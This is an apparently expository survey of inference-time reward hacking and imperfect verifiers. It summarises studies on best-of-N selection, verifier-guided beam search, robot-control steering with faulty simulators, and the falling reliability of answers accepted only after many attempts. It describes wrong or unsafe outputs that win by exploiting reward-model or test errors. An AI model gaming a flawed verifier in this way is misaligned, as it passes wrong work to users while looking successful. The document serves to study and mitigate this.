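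Labelling answers usually takes more work than drawing and scoring them, but a tester doesn't have to label them all. A tester who drew and scored 100,000 answers to a question, then labelled only the top 100, would probably find overscored answers that occur once in 10,000 samples, since the pool would contain about ten of them, all at the top. Finding one-in-a-million answers this way would still take millions of samples.

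### Planting errors in the top scores

Researchers can avoid searching for rare errors by putting errors into a verifier themselves. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write 60,000 responses to one prompt from a summarization dataset, then scored them with a reward model. For most responses, they defined true quality as equal to the score. For a chosen share of the highest-scoring responses, they reversed the relationship, so that a higher score meant lower quality.

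As N grew, the true quality of the winning response rose and then fell. Khalaf and colleagues varied the size of the reversed share and found that the effect was still substantial when it covered only the top 5 percent. In that case, from about 50 samples on, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen setting achieved an expected true quality 10 percent higher than plain best-of-N.

A reversed region covering 5 percent of samples is too large to count as rare in the two-rate model. With 50 samples, the winner has a 92 percent chance of coming from that region, so the rank formula predicts an early decline. The experiment confirms that reversing a small top share of the ranking is enough to cause a decline, even when the score is perfect everywhere else. It can't show how often real reward models have such a region, because the researchers built it in.

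They also tried reward models whose errors they had not placed by hand. They trained small models on the preferences of an established reward model, AlpacaRM, in some cases after flipping a quarter of the labels, and treated AlpacaRM's ratings as the truth. Each small model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some of these models, the winner's true rating again rose and then fell. The paper also proves conditions under which such a curve can have only one peak.

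### A simulator with known faults

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a different kind of verifier. Their generator was π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. At each decision, it proposed between 1 and 75 short movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it equally on safety and progress on the task. The simulated robot carried out the highest-scoring movement and then chose again.

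The researchers gave the verifying simulator one of three faults. The first added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The faults affected only the scores, so the researchers could rescore every chosen movement with the unaltered simulator and compare the two scores.

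They focused mainly on movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe but that broke a safety rule, such as touching an obstacle or a human hand. To count these under the position errors, they took saved decisions with 75 candidates each and replayed the choice using only the first few candidates. The replay discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and picked the best of the rest. The number of decisions where it picked an unsafe movement that looked safe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

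Part of that rise may come from how Khattar and colleagues counted. They left out decisions at which no movement looked safe, and there were 268 of these with 5 candidates but none with 75. The omitted decisions were probably among the more dangerous ones, so some of the extra 66 unsafe choices may have occurred at decisions that the 5-candidate count left out. The other two faults gave the same trend without this problem. As N grew, unsafe choices that looked safe rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one, while the number of decisions changed by less than 1 percent. All these counts cover 40 of the study's 60 cases, because the researchers had saved the necessary records only for the two easier levels of difficulty.

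A rise in this type of mistake need not make the robot worse overall, because extra candidates also include better movements. Over all 60 cases, with ten runs of each, the results were:

| Verifier | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate simulator, N = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position errors, N = 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak, N = 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
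| Arm too strong, N = 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Averaged over the three faults, safe completion rose from 43.8 percent with one candidate to 47.0 percent with 75. The faults removed about half of the benefit of an accurate verifier and most of the reduction in violations. With position errors, the chosen movements scored 0.190 on average when their accurate score was 0.020, yet safe completion was no lower than with a single candidate.

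The sharp declines occurred in particular groups and tasks, which the researchers selected after seeing the results. With the strong arm, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving human hands fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75. When the researchers increased the runs per task from 10 to 18, the decline was still there, from 77 to 64 percent, so it is probably more than chance. A similar drop on a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks became weaker with the extra runs. When the task was to hand over a soda can, with position errors, safe completion fell from 50 percent with 5 candidates to 10 percent with 75, but each of these figures comes from only ten runs.

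Even the better-supported decline doesn't fully match the two-rate model. In the strong-arm groups, the average predicted score of the chosen movements also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, probably because the robot ended up in different situations. Placing a frying pan with position errors was a clearer case of misleading high scores. Between 5 and 75 candidates, the predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate score of the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. But the robot reached 100 percent on this task with the accurate simulator and almost never completed it here with any number of candidates, so its accuracy could hardly fall further.

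Robot control also repeats the selection many times. A run has up to 40 decisions, so with 75 candidates per decision the simulator may score 3,000 movements, and a single unsafe choice is enough to spoil the run. The number of runs with at least two unsafe choices that looked safe rose with N for all three faults.

### High-scoring wrong answers on school maths

Nobody planted the errors in Yu, Wu and Block (2026), *From Curiosity to Caution*. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and picked the winner with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks:

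| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

With two newer reward models, both from the Skywork family, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell as more samples were drawn. The drop was much larger than the one Cobbe and colleagues had seen on the same benchmark beyond 400 solutions.

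In the two-rate model, a loss of this size on GSM8K would follow if roughly one in 5,000 answers to each question were overscored. It would also follow if overscored answers were common on about a tenth of the questions that the system could otherwise solve and absent from the rest. The average curve doesn't show which is true, since both cases produce a similar drop by N = 512.

Yu and colleagues give examples of these high-scoring wrong answers. In one question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. Raymond does 200 pounds and David 100, so the answer is 100. One response correctly calculated David's amount, but then halved that instead of Sarah's to get Raymond's, which gave a difference of 50. It explained each of its numbered steps at length, and the reward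 model ranked it first out of 1,000 responses. On a different question, a short, correct response ranked 976th out of 1,000.

One possible explanation for these rare wrong answers is the reward model's training. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers and can be accurate on similar ones. Some features, such as length or a step-by-step layout, tend to accompany good answers in the training data, so the model scores answers with those features higher. This does little harm on typical answers, but a large pool also contains unusual wrong answers with many of these features, and choosing the highest score selects them.

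With any learned verifier, overscored mistakes can be individually very rare and still common as a group. Suppose there are 1,000 different kinds, each of which occurs in one answer in a million. Together they make up one answer in 1,000, enough to put the peak at 44 samples in the earlier example. A training set of 100,000 labelled answers has only about a 10 percent chance of containing any particular kind. Training the verifier on the mistakes that do turn up would leave most of the other kinds uncorrected.

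As evidence for their explanation, Yu and colleagues built a measure of how unfamiliar an answer is and subtracted it from the reward model's score. Accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples rose from 71.5 to 81.1 percent, close to its peak of 82.6 percent. They trained the measure on the generator's own answers to GSM8K training questions, as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. The improvement therefore shows that the overscored answers that won without the penalty were unusual for the generator, which is not quite the same as being unlike the reward model's training data.

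Formatting also makes the decline harder to interpret. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker, which the high-scoring wrong answers often left out, so the penalty may have worked partly by rejecting badly formatted answers. According to the paper, most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer, but not all follow the format. If the grader marked correct but misformatted answers as wrong, they account for some of the measured decline. Choosing the most familiar answer without a reward model gave 80.3 percent at 512 samples, higher than the reward model's best result. The reward model was therefore poor at ranking these answers to begin with, and a stronger one might show a smaller decline.

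### When the verifier scores every step

Best-of-N scores only finished answers. Some systems use a verifier earlier, to score partial solutions and decide which to continue. In beam search, a common method, the generator writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best few. It then writes several continuations of each one it kept, scores those, and so on until the solutions are complete. A good verifier saves a lot of work because the system stops extending solutions that have already gone wrong.

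Searching over partial solutions gives an imperfect verifier many more chances to make a harmful mistake. Suppose the system writes 64 partial solutions at each of eight steps and keeps eight each time. It scores 512 fragments to produce eight finished solutions. If one fragment in 1,000 is overscored, the search has a 40 percent chance of encountering at least one. With the same error rate, best-of-N with eight finished answers would encounter one less than 1 percent of the time. The error can also spread, because each surviving fragment gets eight continuations. If the verifier overscores all the continuations of a bad fragment, they can fill all eight places at the next step.

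Search also discards partial solutions permanently. Suppose that at each step the verifier has a 95 percent chance of keeping at least one candidate that could lead to a correct answer, if there is one. The chance that at least one remains after ten steps is then about 60 percent. Best-of-N may choose a wrong answer, but any correct ones stay in the pool, where another selection method could still find them.

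Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the loss from this discarding. They compared beam search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators and two types of step verifier. One type estimated the chance that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. They measured coverage against the number of finished solutions.

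Search started far ahead with one solution but fell behind as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K, search with the step-correctness verifier led by more than 20 percentage points with one solution, had fallen behind at 16, and was about 5 points behind at 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, search with the other verifier lost its lead at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. The comparison favored search, which used considerably more computation because it wrote eight candidates at every step for each solution it finished.

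The gap grew with difficulty. For one of the generators, DeepSeekMath 7B, with the verifier that estimated the chance of success, search differed from repeated sampling by the following number of percentage points on MATH:

| Finished solutions | Easiest problems | Middle level | Hardest problems | Hardest problems, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |

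For the last column, the researchers trained the generator and verifier only on easier problems. The larger loss there fits the idea that verifiers are least reliable on unfamiliar material, although the problems were also unfamiliar to the generator.

To find out why search failed, Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failures, valid partial solutions were available at every step, but at some point the verifier ranked all of them too low to keep. In the rest, the generator had produced none. The verifier failed most often when valid partial solutions were scarce and the search depended on it most.

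Search still covered more problems as it produced more solutions, only more slowly than repeated sampling did, so a crossover of this kind is not a decline in A(N). Coverage also leaves out the final choice of an answer. In a second experiment, which comes closer to showing a decline, Yu, Li and Wang kept the number of surviving solutions at eight and increased the number of candidates per step from 16 to 128. Coverage did not improve, and in some settings it fell. Adding independent samples can't lower coverage, but in a beam search, a new candidate that the verifier overscores can push out a valid one.

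### How small step errors add up

Small errors can harm a step-by-step method, as rare, extreme ones can. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small errors at every step can add up over a long answer. Their ideal score for a step is the average final reward the generator would earn if it continued from that point. With exact scores, a system can write an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the score. If the final reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the finished answers are then distributed exactly like the generator's correct answers.

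The first example uses strings of the letters a, b and c, where every string without a c is correct, so the true score is the same whether the next letter is a or b. Suppose the verifier overrates strings that end in a by 10 percent. The system then picks a 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. In a string of 100 letters, the difference is barely detectable. A string of 10,000 letters has about 238 more a's than expected, which is nearly five standard deviations, so the system almost never writes a typical correct string. In general, the distance between the actual and ideal distributions grows at least in proportion to the size of the verifier's error times the square root of the length, until it approaches its maximum.

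All the strings in this example are still correct, so only variety suffers. In the second example, quality suffers too. The reward is the share of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and the verifier's score reflects every digit except the newest. This score is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it is the same for both choices of the next digit, so it can't influence the choice. The ideal procedure would choose a 1 about 73 percent of the time, but the system chooses it 50 percent of the time, as it would without a verifier.

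Both results concern the length of an answer, not the number of samples. They help explain why a verifier that looks accurate on single steps may guide a long solution badly. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the growth of errors depends on the procedure. They propose one called VGB, which can backtrack and provably avoids this growth under certain conditions.

Beam search can fail even when every step score is exact. In a simplified version of their third example, the generator produces a string of 20 digits, picking 0 or 1 at random each time. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Any string that starts with 1 gets a reward of 2/1,024. A string that starts with 0 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the full reward, so its average reward is 1/1,024, half that of a string that starts with 1. Beam search keeps the partial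 strings with the highest average reward. Unless it keeps more than 512 at a time, it drops every string that starts with 0 before reaching the last ten digits, and it ends with a reward of 2/1,024. Choosing each digit at random in proportion to the same exact scores gives an average reward of at least 1/3.

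## Why an answer accepted only after many attempts deserves less trust

Some systems draw answers until a verifier accepts one, then submit it. An answer accepted on the tenth attempt is usually less likely to be right than one accepted on the first, because the questions that need that many attempts are mostly hard ones. Allowing more attempts still never lowers accuracy on any question, provided the verifier has fixed error rates and accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

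### Easy questions finish first

On a single question, an accepted answer is as likely to be correct at attempt 100 as at attempt 1. After the verifier has rejected 99 samples, the hundredth is still a fresh draw, so it is correct and accepted with probability pT, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)F.

Now take a set of questions, half easy and half hard. A sample is correct with probability 0.5 on an easy question and 0.01 on a hard one. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 2 percent of wrong ones. On easy questions it accepts 51 percent of samples, and 98 percent of those are correct. On hard questions it accepts only 3 percent of samples, and 34 percent of those are correct. Anyone who sees an accepted answer without knowing which kind of question it came from can learn something from the attempt number:

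| Attempt at which the first answer passes | Share of these answers from hard questions | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 94% |
| 2 | 10% | 91% |
| 3 | 19% | 86% |
| 5 | 47% | 68% |
| 10 | 96% | 36% |
| 20 | over 99% | 34% |

Each round of attempts settles about half of the remaining easy questions but only 3 percent of the remaining hard ones. By the tenth attempt, almost no easy questions are left, so precision is nearly as low as it is on hard questions.

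Accuracy over the whole set rises all the same. The next table counts every question, including those on which the verifier rejects everything:

| Limit on attempts | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Share of submitted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 1% | 73% | 94% |
| 10 | 53% | 10% | 37% | 85% |
| 100 | 65% | 33% | 2% | 67% |

Raising the limit from 10 attempts to 100 increases the share of right answers by 12 points and the share of wrong answers by 23 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

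### When the effect can reverse

Precision falls with each further attempt whenever the questions that need more attempts to produce an accepted answer also have lower precision. This is always true when difficulty varies and T and F are the same for every question, with T above F, because a lower p makes acceptance rarer and an accepted answer less reliable.

The effect can reverse when the tests' error rates differ between questions. Suppose p is 0.1 for every question, but half the questions have strict tests that pass no wrong answers and the other half have loose tests that pass half of all wrong answers. The loosely tested questions tend to get a passing answer early, and that answer is usually wrong. Only 31 percent of the answers that pass at the first attempt are correct, compared with 99 percent of those that first pass at the tenth.

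The evidence on real verifiers is mixed. Zhou and colleagues divided problems into four levels of difficulty and found that language-model verifiers accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, with no clear trend in how often they rejected wrong ones. That pattern strengthens the late-acceptance effect. If the verifier in the main example accepted only half of the correct answers to hard questions, its precision on them would drop from 34 to 20 percent. Iyengar, however, found that a verifier of software patches was more lenient on easy issues, which weakens the effect. The public tests in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, passed no wrong programs for most problems but many for a few. Han likewise treats the chance of a false acceptance as a property of each question rather than as fixed for the verifier.

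### Weak programmers with unlimited attempts

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, later presented at ICLR 2026), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan tested how much repeated attempts can improve a weak model's results. Their generators ranged from small models such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen to GPT-4o, and included several from the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families. The tasks were short Python problems from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They again used the original tests as the verifier and the larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the ground truth. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

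In one HumanEval task, which asks for the positive numbers in a list, a wrong program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The program, written by CodeGen-6B, picked out the positive numbers correctly but also rounded each one down to a whole number. It failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy on a task approaches the share of its passing programs that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues estimated this ceiling for each model and found that it rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy. For several weak models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single program, so no number of attempts would let them catch up.

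These ceilings may be too high for the weakest models, because the main estimates leave out tasks for which no program passed. After 1,000 attempts per task, Command Light still had no passing program for a substantial fraction of tasks. The researchers therefore also calculated bounds that count the missing tasks as all correct or all incorrect. Poor tests on some tasks caused much of the gap between models. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90 percent of passing programs were correct.

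Stroebl and colleagues also found that passing programs were more often wrong when the model had needed more attempts to produce them. Their explanation is the one given above, that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model and the easy ones were solved within a few attempts. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and they had no intuitive explanation for this difference.

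Part of the reason may be how quickly easy questions finish. If p on the easy half of the example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, those questions would go much longer without an accepted answer. Precision would then fall only from 74 percent at the first attempt to 66 percent at the tenth, instead of from 94 to 36 percent. A stronger model finishes its easy questions sooner, so its late acceptances come almost entirely from hard ones.

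### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Accuracy scores a wrong answer and no answer the same, but for a programmer, a program with a hidden bug may be much worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct answer a reward of 1, a wrong answer a penalty of c, and no answer a reward of 0. Another attempt is then worth making only if its chance of producing an accepted correct answer is more than c times its chance of producing an accepted wrong one. This means that more than c/(1 + c) of the answers first accepted at that attempt must be correct. That threshold is 50 percent when c is 1 and 80 percent when c is 4.

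The paper's appendix gives values for a simple model, based on Llama 3.1 8B and HumanEval. The generator solves 58 percent of tasks with probability 0.87 per attempt and the other 42 percent with probability 0.13. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These values give:

| Attempt | Tasks still open | First pass is correct | First pass is wrong | Precision | Largest penalty at which the attempt pays |
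|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 33% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 18% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 12% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% | 0.62 |

The third and fourth columns are shares of all tasks. With a penalty of 1, the expected reward is 0.449 after one attempt, 0.472 after two and 0.461 after three, so two attempts is the best limit. With a penalty of 4, the expected reward is 0.118 after one attempt and negative after two. With a penalty above 5.1, it is best not to answer. With a penalty below about 0.6, every further attempt raises the expected reward, because even on the hard tasks the rewards for correct passing programs outweigh the penalties for wrong ones.

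In their main experiment, Stroebl and colleagues used the sampled programs instead of this model. They shuffled the 200 programs for each task 1,000 times and averaged the reward for every limit up to 200 attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. They report that the best limit is often below 10, even when computation costs nothing. With low penalties, the best limit was much higher for models whose precision fell slowly.

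The downward curves in this experiment show reward, which can fall while accuracy is still rising. With a penalty of zero, reward equals accuracy and never falls. The result also depends on penalties that the researchers chose, which are not estimates of the harm a hidden bug would do in any real application.

If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, a verifier can make results worse when there is only one attempt. Iyengar tested an AI agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The agent resolved 32.5 percent of issues when it submitted its only patch without checking it. It resolved 25.1 percent when it submitted the patch only if the verifier scored it at least 0.5, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second try. A user who would rather have no patch than a faulty one might still prefer the verifier.

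The same choice arises when a system stops at the first accepted answer to a question and uses the compute it saves for more attempts at questions with no accepted answer yet. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, this raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points compared with making a fixed number of attempts per question. But the extra attempts all go to questions on which every earlier attempt was rejected, and accepted answers to those questions are usually the least reliable. The gain could therefore disappear if wrong answers are penalized.

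### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Papers on imperfect verifiers use "false positive rate" for two quantities. One is the share F of wrong answers that pass, which is the standard meaning in statistics. The other is the share of passing answers that are wrong, or 1 minus precision, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The two can move in opposite directions as the generator improves.

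For a single question, or for questions of equal difficulty, the odds that a passing answer is wrong are

(1 − p)/p × F/T

A better generator may raise F, but it also lowers the odds of a mistake, (1 − p)/p. In the earlier example of two models that are right 10 and 90 percent of the time, F was about 21 times as high for the stronger model, but its odds of a mistake were 1/81 as high. As a result, 3 percent of its passing programs were wrong, compared with 12 percent of the weaker model's.

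The main papers report the following:

| Study | What it measures | With a stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Stroebl and colleagues | Share of passing programs that are wrong | Falls |
| Iyengar, on programming tests | Share of wrong programs that pass | Rises |
| Zhou and colleagues | Share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects | Falls, so more wrong answers pass |
| Pandit and colleagues | Share of wrong steps that the verifier catches | Lower for the two stronger generators than for the weakest |

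Iyengar reused the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released and presented the rise in F as a replication of their result. The two papers measure different quantities, and both findings can be true of the same programs. A test designer needs to know the share of wrong programs that pass, while someone deciding whether to use a program that passed needs to know the share of passing programs that are wrong.

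### False positives by the number of attempts needed

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often accepted maths solutions are faulty in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouping problems by how many attempts it took to get an accepted solution. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and the verifier checked only whether the final answer matched a reference answer. In the easiest group, one of the first two solutions was accepted and the other was rejected. The first accepted solution came at attempt 3 or 4 in the second group, and at attempts 5 to 8 in the third.

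Three mathematicians with PhDs then judged 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group. The table gives the share of accepted solutions that each judge found faulty:

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
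| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28 and 35 percent could easily be due to chance, but the increase from 28 to 49 percent probably isn't. All three judges also found the same trend, though they disagreed widely about how high the percentages were. Only one mathematician judged each solution, so the study could not measure how consistent the human judgments were.

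These percentages include solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, which Rao and colleagues also counted as false positives. Such solutions probably account for most of the total, because every accepted solution matched the reference answer. In one example, the problem asked for two values but the reference answer gave only one, and some accepted solutions reached that value through steps that made no sense. The table therefore supports the claim that late acceptances deserve less trust, but it doesn't show how fast the accuracy of final answers falls.

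Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share of false positives rises with the number of attempts. Their proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct solution and a fixed share F of wrong ones, and that before any attempts, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It then considers a problem on which the verifier accepts only the last of N solutions:

1. If s = p + (1 − p)F is the chance of acceptance, the probability of this outcome is s(1 − s)^(N−1).
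2. Going from N to N + 1 multiplies that probability by 1 − s, which is smaller for larger p. A longer wait therefore shifts belief towards lower values of p.
3. For a given p, the chance that an accepted solution is wrong is (1 − p)F/s, which rises as p falls. Its expected value must therefore rise with N.

Under these assumptions, averaging over p gives a simple formula for the expected share of false positives:

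NF / (1 + NF)

With F = 2 percent, the formula gives 2 percent at the first attempt, 17 percent at the tenth, 50 percent at the fiftieth and 67 percent at the hundredth. It also comes close to the mathematicians' judgments if we assume that one faulty solution in six passes, giving 25 percent at two attempts, 33 to 40 percent at three or four, and 45 to 57 percent at five to eight. This is only a rough check, since F was chosen to fit three numbers.

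The formula's value approaches 100 percent as N grows, and Rao and colleagues conclude that the examples gained from very large N are almost all spurious. The limit is 100 percent because the assumption about p allows for problems that the generator almost never solves. In the example with easy and hard questions, p is never below 0.01, and the share of wrong answers among late acceptances levels off at 66 percent. The level this share eventually reaches therefore depends on how many nearly unsolvable problems a set contains.

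### Training on whatever passes

Developers also use repeated sampling to collect training data. They draw solutions to many problems and keep those that pass a check. Since easy problems would otherwise dominate the data, some methods make extra attempts at hard ones. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule of two attempts at every problem, ten at each problem still unsolved, and 100 at each one unsolved after that.

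In the example with easy and hard questions, where 2 percent of wrong answers pass, this schedule would have the following effect:

| Round | Attempts per open question | Share of all examples collected | Share of the round's examples that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 23% | 6% |
| 2 | 10 | 32% | 14% |
| 3 | 100 | 45% | 66% |

Although the verifier rejects 98 percent of wrong answers, 35 percent of the examples in the whole data set would be wrong. Most of the errors would come from the hardest questions, for which the developers most wanted good examples.

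Checking final answers against a reliable reference removes wrong answers but not bad reasoning. *AdaSTaR* (2025), a paper on models that train on their own solutions, gives an example. The problem is to find how many pieces of junk mail each house should get if a mailman has 24 pieces for a block of six houses. One solution mistakenly divided the 24 pieces among six blocks instead of six houses. Its answer, four, was still correct, so a check of the final answer would keep it.

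Stroebl and colleagues found that incorrect programs that passed weak tests also conformed less closely to instructions about naming, comments and line length than correct programs did. They suggest that a weak generator paired with an imperfect verifier may not produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model, but they didn't test this by training one.

Rao and colleagues did train models, with mixed results. In each of four rounds, a model attempted 40,000 problems N times each. It then trained on pairs made up of one accepted and one rejected solution to the same problem. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was:

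| Model | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |

More attempts made the Llama model slightly worse, even though N = 16 produced three times as many training pairs as N = 2. The Qwen models stayed about the same or improved a little. When the researchers trained the Llama model on 5,000 pairs for each N, accuracy stayed between 21.3 and 21.4 percent. If the pairs from larger N contained more false positives, the extra false positives did no measurable harm in that test.

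Another experiment shows why a larger share of errors doesn't always make training worse. The researchers replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20 percent of the problems. The Llama model found a solution matching the false answer in 28.1 percent of cases with 16 attempts and 4.3 percent with two. Yet after four rounds, accuracy was 19.1 percent with 16 attempts and 12.7 percent with two. Rao and colleagues attribute the poor result with two attempts to a shortage of usable examples; the extra attempts added many more good solutions as well as many more errors.

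They propose making two attempts. If both fail, they show the model one failed attempt along with the right answer and ask for a corrected solution. A filter keeps the correction only if its reasoning leads the model to the same answer when the answer is hidden. With this method, the Llama model reached 22.2 percent on the original data and 20.4 percent with the false reference answers, both slightly better than with 16 attempts.

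Developers who do collect late acceptances can use the record of attempts to decide which ones to recheck. If the verifier accepts all correct answers, and a share s of all samples for a question, then an accepted answer is correct with probability

(s − F) / (s(1 − F))

If the verifier accepts 2 percent of wrong answers (F = 2 percent), an accepted answer has a 98 percent chance of being right when half the samples pass and a 34 percent chance when 3 percent pass. If only one sample in 100 passes, wrong answers alone could explain it, so the acceptance is almost no evidence that the answer is right. Drawing more samples after the first acceptance gives a better estimate of s, the share that pass. F should be estimated from the generator's own wrong answers to similar questions, since Han notes that a verifier can be good at catching other errors and still miss these. The rule also fails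 when the verifier accepts a common mistake, because most samples may then pass and be wrong.

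## Predicting the number of samples at which accuracy peaks

If we knew local precision at every rank, we could compute A(N) exactly and find its peak. But precision is hardest to measure at the top ranks, so methods for choosing N rely on assumptions. Some assume a shape for the whole curve, and others assume a limit on the verifier's errors or a distribution for its scores.

A rough estimate of the peak is often good enough, because accuracy changes slowly near it. In the three-band example, accuracy peaks at 43 samples but stays within one percentage point of its maximum from 31 to 66 samples. Drawing 20 times as many samples as at the peak, however, would lower accuracy from 86 to 50 percent.

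### A curve fitted to measured quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton proposed an early formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the ratings of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those ratings. In best-of-N sampling, a small model selected the sample it scored highest, and the large model then rated that sample. As N grew, the selected sample's rating from the large model rose and then fell.

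Their formula uses a distance d, which measures how far selection shifts the submitted answers from the generator's ordinary ones. Averaged over the winning ranks, the natural logarithm of the winner's rank density, N·u^(N−1), is log N − (N − 1)/N, and d is its square root:

d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

This distance grows slowly, from 1.9 at N = 100 to 2.4 at N = 1,000 and 2.9 at N = 10,000. The gain in true quality over a single sample is

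gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to measurements. The benefit of selection, αd, grows in proportion to the distance, while the loss, βd², grows with its square. Setting the derivative, α − 2βd, to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The whole gain disappears at twice that distance.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 samples, and the gain disappears only at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. If the fitted ratio α/β were 10 percent too low or too high, the formula would put the peak at 68 or 343 samples. Drawing either number of samples would lose only 1 percent of the best possible gain.

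Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000. The formula still fitted well when they then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 samples, so it forecast results beyond those used to choose it. In their experiments, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model.

The formula describes these experiments but can't hold for every verifier. It falls without limit as d grows instead of leveling off, though accuracy can't go below zero. It also fails on the three-band example, where fitting it to the gains at N = 4 and N = 16 gives β = −0.23. The fitted curve therefore rises forever, while the actual accuracy peaks at N = 43.

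### Balancing missed answers against scoring errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the verifier's average error, measured as ε², the mean squared difference between score and true reward over the generator's samples. They assume that samples are independent and that true rewards and scores both lie between 0 and a maximum R.

They compare best-of-N with an ideal source of good answers. A number C measures how rare those answers are for the generator. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the ideal source to its probability under the generator, averaged over answers drawn from the ideal source. For questions with right and wrong answers, the ideal source can be the generator restricted to its correct answers. If the generator answers correctly with probability p, this restriction makes each correct answer 1/p times as likely,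 so C = 1/p.

Up to an unspecified constant factor, the average true reward of best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + ε√N

The first term covers the risk that the pool contains no good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers the risk of a misleading score. Best-of-N is at most N times as likely as a single draw to return any particular answer, so the winner's mean squared scoring error is at most Nε² and its average error is at most ε√N.

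The two terms are equal when N is about

(R·C·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3)

and the limit on the shortfall is then proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The result also requires N to be at least a constant times C·log(R/ε).

Huang and colleagues proved that no better general guarantee exists for best-of-N. For any N, best-of-N has a shortfall of at least about ε√N on some problem with a small C, and of at least about ε^(2/3) on some problem. A more cautious method of theirs, which gives less weight to very high scores, has a shortfall proportional to ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε.

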